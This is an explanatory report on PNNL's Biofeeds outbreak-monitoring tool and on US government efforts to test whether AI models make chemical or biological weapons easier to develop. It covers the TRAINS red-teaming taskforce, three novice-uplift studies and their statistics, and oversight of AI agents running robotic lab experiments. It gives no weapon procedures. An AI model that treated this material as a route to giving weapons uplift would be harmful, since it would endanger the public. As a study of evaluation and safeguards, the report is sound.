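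The contest's algorithms examine the organism's genes, whereas PNNL's proposal examines the host's response. The algorithms could give a warning before anyone falls ill, but they would have to infer harm from a sequence that may resemble nothing in the training data. Investigators could combine the two approaches, using sequencing to search the environment and host measurements to check whether a suspicious organism is making people ill.

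### How Biofeeds works

Biofeeds depends on somebody noticing an illness and writing about it. Staff from PNNL and NBIC, the DHS biosurveillance centre that uses the tool, described the first version in *NBIC Biofeeds* (2017). Software collected articles, and analysts labelled them by hand. In the planned second version, software would suggest labels and a person would confirm them.

A second *NBIC Biofeeds* article, from 2018, reported that analysts still did most of the labelling. By then the tool had drawn on more than 70,000 sources and was showing users about 9,000 new articles a day. PNNL's *Tracking a Pandemic* (2020) describes a more automated process that handled articles in 90 languages and used about 1,500 possible labels, up from about 600 in 2018.

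| Step | What happens | Automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software gathers articles from news services, government websites and other feeds | Mostly; analysts add articles from some subscription sites |
| Tagging | Software labels the threat, place, effects and response | Mostly; analysts can add tags |
| Filtering | Software selects the articles most likely to matter | Yes |
| Review | Analysts search the articles, compare them and judge their importance | No |
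| Alerts | Software sends emails and feeds that match each user's interests | Partly; in 2018, analysts' tags triggered them |
| Retraining | Software updates its models every month from analysts' tags | Yes |

Besides the name of a disease, the labels can record that healthcare workers are ill, that a pathogen has appeared in a new region or that the symptoms are unusual. An analyst could use these labels to find an outbreak of a disease that has no name yet, so Biofeeds depends less on lists of known pathogens than a laboratory test for one organism does. *Text-based Analytics for Biosurveillance*, a 2018 book chapter from PNNL, outlines how software can first score an article's relevance and then extract who was affected, what happened, and where and when.

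Simple keyword searches are bad at finding outbreaks. "Crypto" can refer to *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, or to digital currency. Place names are also ambiguous, because many diseases and organisations have a place in their name. PNNL's algorithms therefore use several sentences of context.

Translating every foreign-language article would be expensive. In *Machine Learning for Identifying Relevance to Biosurveillance in Multilingual Text*, researchers from PNNL and Tulane University compared two ways of sorting Chinese, Arabic and French articles before translation. One represented words as numbers that reflect their meaning, and the other grouped articles by topic. Local newspapers may carry the first report of an outbreak, so filters that work only in English could miss the most useful articles.

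### Why most alerts are irrelevant

Even a good filter will pass many irrelevant articles when relevant ones are rare. In this invented example, Biofeeds collects 20,000 articles in a day, of which 1% are relevant. The filter passes 95% of relevant articles (its sensitivity) and 5% of irrelevant ones (its false positive rate).

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
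| Passed to analysts | 190 | 990 | 1,180 |
| Discarded | 10 | 18,810 | 18,820 |

Only 190 of the 1,180 articles that reach analysts, about 16%, are relevant. The filter is still useful because, at one minute per article, analysts would need about 20 hours to read what it passes and 333 hours to read everything. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would raise the relevant share to 49%. But if only 0.1% of all articles were relevant, less than 2% of what the original filter passes would be relevant, and analysts might start to skim it.

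Missing ten articles may not matter in a large outbreak, which produces so many that analysts will probably see some of the others. But the first sign of a new disease might be a single report in a local paper. That report could be unusually hard for the filter to catch because it contains no disease name and resembles few of the training articles.

Monthly retraining could make this worse. NBIC's director told reporters in 2020 that the system learned from analysts' use of it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Uses Machine Learning in COVID-19 Biosurveillance*. Analysts mostly tag what the filter shows them, so an article the filter wrongly discards may never become a training example. They could check a random sample of the discarded articles, but in the example above they would have to read about 1,900 to find one that was relevant. Testing the filter on the earliest reports of past outbreaks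 would take less work.

### What users have reported

PNNL's and NBIC's descriptions of Biofeeds omit its sensitivity and false positive rate. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) contains the most independent assessment, although it covers NBIC as a whole. Officials from 11 of 12 federal agencies said they used NBIC's products, along with other sources. GAO had chosen agencies that already knew or worked with NBIC, so their answers are weak evidence of how useful other agencies would find it. It is also unclear how many people read the alerts. Between 2019 and 2022, recipients opened about 16–21% of NBIC's emails in an average year, though officials said most could see the key points of the daily list in a preview.

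GAO also found that none of the quantitative performance measures in NBIC's strategic plan had a numerical target. It recommended clearer measures with deadlines, and DHS agreed. For Biofeeds, an obvious measure would be how many days the analysts' first alert came before or after an official notice.

The tool's best-known use was during COVID-19. PNNL says analysts used it in late December 2019 to start following an unidentified viral pneumonia in China. They tagged more than 5,000 articles on the disease between January and September 2020, while the software kept collecting reports on other outbreaks, such as plague in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Several agencies told GAO that NBIC's products were particularly helpful early in the pandemic, when information was scarce.

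This shows that analysts found the tool useful, but not that it gave an earlier warning than other sources. Biofeeds collects published reports, so somebody had already written about the pneumonia. PNNL also does not say whether the software flagged the first report or an analyst searched for it. Doctors may well notice an outbreak before the software or an analyst does. GAO noted in its July 2026 report that disease surveillance still relies on "astute clinicians", whose phone calls to health departments can arrive sooner than formal data.

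Forecasting could in principle give earlier warning than any published report. PNNL researchers screened 16,148 articles on predicting infectious disease for a DTRA-funded review and analysed 237 in depth. According to PNNL's *Strengthening Biopreparedness* (2022), more than half of the studies forecast diseases that infect both animals and people, but fewer than 5% included more than one species. Fewer than 10% dealt with practical essentials such as missing data and uncertainty. A forecast of 500 cases is hard to act on if the reader can't tell whether the likely range is 450 to 550 or 50 to 5,000.

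### The Biosurveillance Ecosystem and DHS's plans

PNNL and NBIC planned to connect Biofeeds to DTRA's Biosurveillance Ecosystem, a platform meant to combine many kinds of health data. According to the 2017 article, this work was under way. NBIC became the platform's sole developer in 2018, but by June 2023 only the communication tools worked. Officials told GAO that the pandemic, reorganisation within DHS and an inadequate contract had slowed the work. DHS awarded a new contract in 2023, and NBIC hoped that analysts could eventually view Biofeeds articles alongside records of wildlife disease. It is unclear whether they can yet.

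It is also unclear whether DHS still uses Biofeeds. The latest public confirmation appears to be from November 2023, when GAO called it NBIC's principal tool for collecting public information and said it collected about 15,000 articles a day. The closure of NBIC's parent office adds to the doubt. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has its own team that scans news and social media for outbreaks, so the government would keep some of this ability without Biofeeds.

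DHS plans to spend more on biosurveillance. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that biosurveillance had become one of the Science and Technology Directorate's top three priorities. Julie Brewer, the directorate's deputy under secretary, said DHS would hire staff for the work and wanted better data integration and more detection equipment in high-threat places. The department has long tested such equipment in New York, where boxes in the subway usually hold about 16 detection technologies. It is considering Austin, Miami and Seattle as further sites. Brewer said the expansion would build on the existing partnership with PNNL, but Wilkinson does not report which of the laboratory's methods DHS would use.

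## Testing whether AI models make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can explain laboratory work to people who have never done any. This helps students and scientists but could also help someone who wants to make a weapon. PNNL has said little publicly about its part in testing for this risk. In late December, PNNL (2024) announced that it had joined TRAINS, the government taskforce that tests AI models. It named two representatives: Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI.

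### PNNL's part in TRAINS

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formed the TRAINS taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, it covers chemical and biological security, nuclear security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members are supposed to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

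The institute chaired the TRAINS taskforce, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health joined at the start. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its national laboratories, including PNNL, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which now leads the taskforce. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

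Baweja said the taskforce gave experts a chance to evaluate models before companies deploy them and to "help determine what risks, if any, the models might present". Hodas hoped the work would show which safeguards new models need. Both were describing what TRAINS could do, about a month after it began. PNNL does not appear to have published any study that measures chemical or biological uplift, and it has not said which models its staff have tested, if any. NIST's page has no test results either. Taskforce members may well share results only with the government or the companies, so PNNL could have done work that is not public.

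PNNL's choice of representatives makes sense, because an uplift study is an experiment on people. PNNL lists human-computer interaction among Hodas's research interests, and a psychologist knows how to run a controlled trial. The laboratory's chemists and biologists could supply the tasks and judge the results.

### The AI Jam

PNNL has described another test of AI models in more detail, but that test addressed a different question. On 28 February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day putting research problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PNNL's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces* (2025), over 100 of them were at PNNL, where the topics included cybersecurity, the power grid, difficult chemical conversions and soil microbe sampling.

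The participants wanted to know whether the models were useful for science, and many were impressed. Nancy Washton, a PNNL chemist, said, "I can do five times as much working with AI." That is her own estimate, and the event had no comparison group working on the same problems without the models. The participants were also experts, who can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help an untrained person, especially one trying to cause harm.

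### Measuring uplift

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers pick a harmless task that needs similar skills. They recruit people with little training and assign them at random to work with or without the model. Both groups can usually search the internet, because a would-be attacker could do that anyway. The researchers then compare how many people in each group succeed:

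uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers also report the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.5 in this example. The ratio can mislead on its own because a rise from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the first adds 3 successes per 100 people and the second adds 60.

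The task has to be hard enough that most people fail without help, since otherwise the model can't improve the success rate much. But if nearly everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare. Detecting a small difference also requires many people. In the example above, researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

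### Three studies of novices

The study closest to what PNNL might do is Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research funds, and the paper does not describe it as TRAINS work.

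Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial for Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each novice was in.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer tasks, with no laboratory work. The study, by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours.

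| Study and outcome | Participants | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: finished on first attempt | 10 | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Los Alamos: finished within two attempts | 10 | 80% | 60% | +20 points |
| Active Site: finished the three core tasks | 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |
| Active Site: finished the cell-growing task | 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
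| Scale AI–SecureBio: accuracy of answers | 57 | – | – | 4.16 times as accurate |

The Los Alamos result suggests a large effect but is based on very few people. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in four. After second attempts, the gap was one person. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare.

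Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study as a pilot and argued that researchers should worry less about statistical significance and more about how people use a model and where they go wrong. While preparing the study, for example, they found that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this could help developers decide where to put safeguards, but a government could not use them to measure how much the risk has risen. The larger studies are more useful for that. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggested that a consortium could run a few big trials and turn the findings into quick tests for each new model. TRAINS might be suitable, although neither PNNL nor NIST has announced such a plan.

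In the Active Site trial, only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the observed success rate with AI to the rate without it is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, and the trial would not have reliably detected either effect.

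Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They decided to pool the results after seeing that completion rates were low, so this estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. A modest benefit seems most likely, but the trial does not rule out the possibility that AI gave no benefit.

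The written study produced a much clearer result, a 4.16-fold improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so lack of time may explain some of their disadvantage. Some of the novices had evaluated language models before, which most people have not.

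All three studies were about biology, and their results may not carry over to chemical weapons, which require different equipment and skills. Companies have also done some testing. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2025 review, reports that OpenAI rated its Deep Research system as medium risk for creating chemical and biological threats. The review names the lack of "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing, as a key reason the rating was not higher.

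### Why written and hands-on tests disagree

Someone answering a written question can copy a correct answer from a model without understanding it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Much of the measured uplift may therefore have come from novices copying the models' answers.

In a laboratory, the same person has to find the right equipment, keep samples clean and notice when something looks wrong. Text is not always the best way to learn these skills. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices also may not recognise bad advice or know which follow-up question would expose it.

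Poor hand skills were only part of the problem. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and chat records in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group who asked for the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 of them then used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Many of the failures had therefore begun with a wrong plan, which the models had often encouraged.

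The 41% probably overstates what the whole group could have done with good advice, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the lab. But better models can fix planning mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also of SecureBio, go further and argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The Active Site trial gives some support to this view, because more than half the novices without AI completed the cell-growing task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But hardly anyone finished the whole sequence in eight weeks, which gives some support to critics of the view.

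All three uplift studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results could easily understate what newer models can do. Newer models still have gaps. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that working scientists had made to published laboratory procedures. The best, Claude Opus 5, earned 59.2% of the available points, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. These were written tasks for models working alone, so they cannot show how a novice would do with the same models. Finding out would require repeating a trial like Active Site's, and the models would probably have changed again by the time it ended.

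### What DHS warned about in 2024

The US government was concerned about scientific AI tools as well as chatbots before it set up TRAINS. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in April 2024 and released it in June. According to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*, the office was mainly worried that AI makes it easier to run experiments that design new molecules, which could help people plan attacks. The office also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates and invented facts, but expected them to become more accurate.

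DHS also saw defensive uses for AI, including tracing an attack to its source, which PNNL's forensic chemists already work on. According to FedScoop, the report recommended credential checks for users of high-risk scientific databases and standards for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models. Both recommendations are relevant to PNNL, which builds its own scientific databases and AI tools.

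### PNNL's molecule generator

PNNL's DarkChem network can propose new molecules and predict their properties. An exercise described by the Future of Life Institute showed that AI systems for drug discovery could be misused to propose large numbers of chemical weapons, most of them not on government watch lists.

DarkChem looks less worrying than those systems. It selects molecules by mass and cross section, neither of which indicates toxicity, and its published version cannot represent sarin or mustard gas. It also gives no instructions for making anything. This risk judgment is inferred from how the software works, because PNNL does not appear to have published a misuse assessment or any safeguards for it. A version trained on other elements or properties would need a new assessment.

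The skill needed to run specialist software has probably also limited misuse. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, could begin to use specialist biological tools. They did not test DarkChem, but if agents can do the same with chemistry software, a user might need much less training to run it.

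### PNNL's automated biology laboratory

In December 2025 PNNL launched the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2), a robotic laboratory for studying microbes that live without oxygen. It began operating in January 2026. The platform belongs to the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a DOE research facility on PNNL's campus. Its 18 instruments can introduce DNA into cells, grow them and measure the results with little human help, according to EMSL's *Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2)*. PNNL wants to use it to find microbes that make fuels and chemicals or extract valuable minerals. A larger version with more than 100 instruments is due to open by 2030.

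No source reports that AMP2 handles dangerous pathogens or that anyone has tried to misuse it, but automated laboratories like it raise wider concerns. In comments on a draft NIST document, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) wrote that robotic laboratories able to make pathogens by themselves would need evaluation and safeguards. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* warns about cyberattacks on automated laboratories. The risks for AMP2, inferred from these general warnings, would be a user who hides the purpose of an experiment, an intruder who changes one, or an AI agent that chooses a harmful one by mistake. The platform's focus on industrial microbes should make the consequences less severe.

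How closely people supervise the AI is therefore important, but PNNL's descriptions leave this unclear. In *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, Rickey wrote that automation engineers would always be "in the loop", running and maintaining the system. Four months later, PNNL's *Decoding the Language of Plants and Microbes Using AI* (2026) described the goal as AI agents running continuous cycles of experiments "without human intervention". Both could be true if the engineers look after the machines while the agents choose the experiments, but then the engineers might not be checking whether the next experiment is safe.

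Access rules provide another check. EMSL (2025) limited AMP2 to projects for DOE's Genesis Mission through fiscal year 2026. It planned to accept competitive proposals from other researchers from fiscal year 2027, which began in October. Reviewers would then see what each applicant intends to do, but EMSL does not mention screening for misuse in its descriptions of the platform. The facility presumably follows ordinary biosafety rules, but those mainly protect staff and the surroundings from accidents.

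Federal policy covers part of the gap. Under a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026, anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* explains that responsibility falls on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. Since DOE funds AMP2, the policy probably applies to DNA ordered for its experiments. It would not cover DarkChem, which proposes small molecules and involves no DNA. A separate policy from July 2026 restricts high-risk biological research but generally does not restrict purely computational work.
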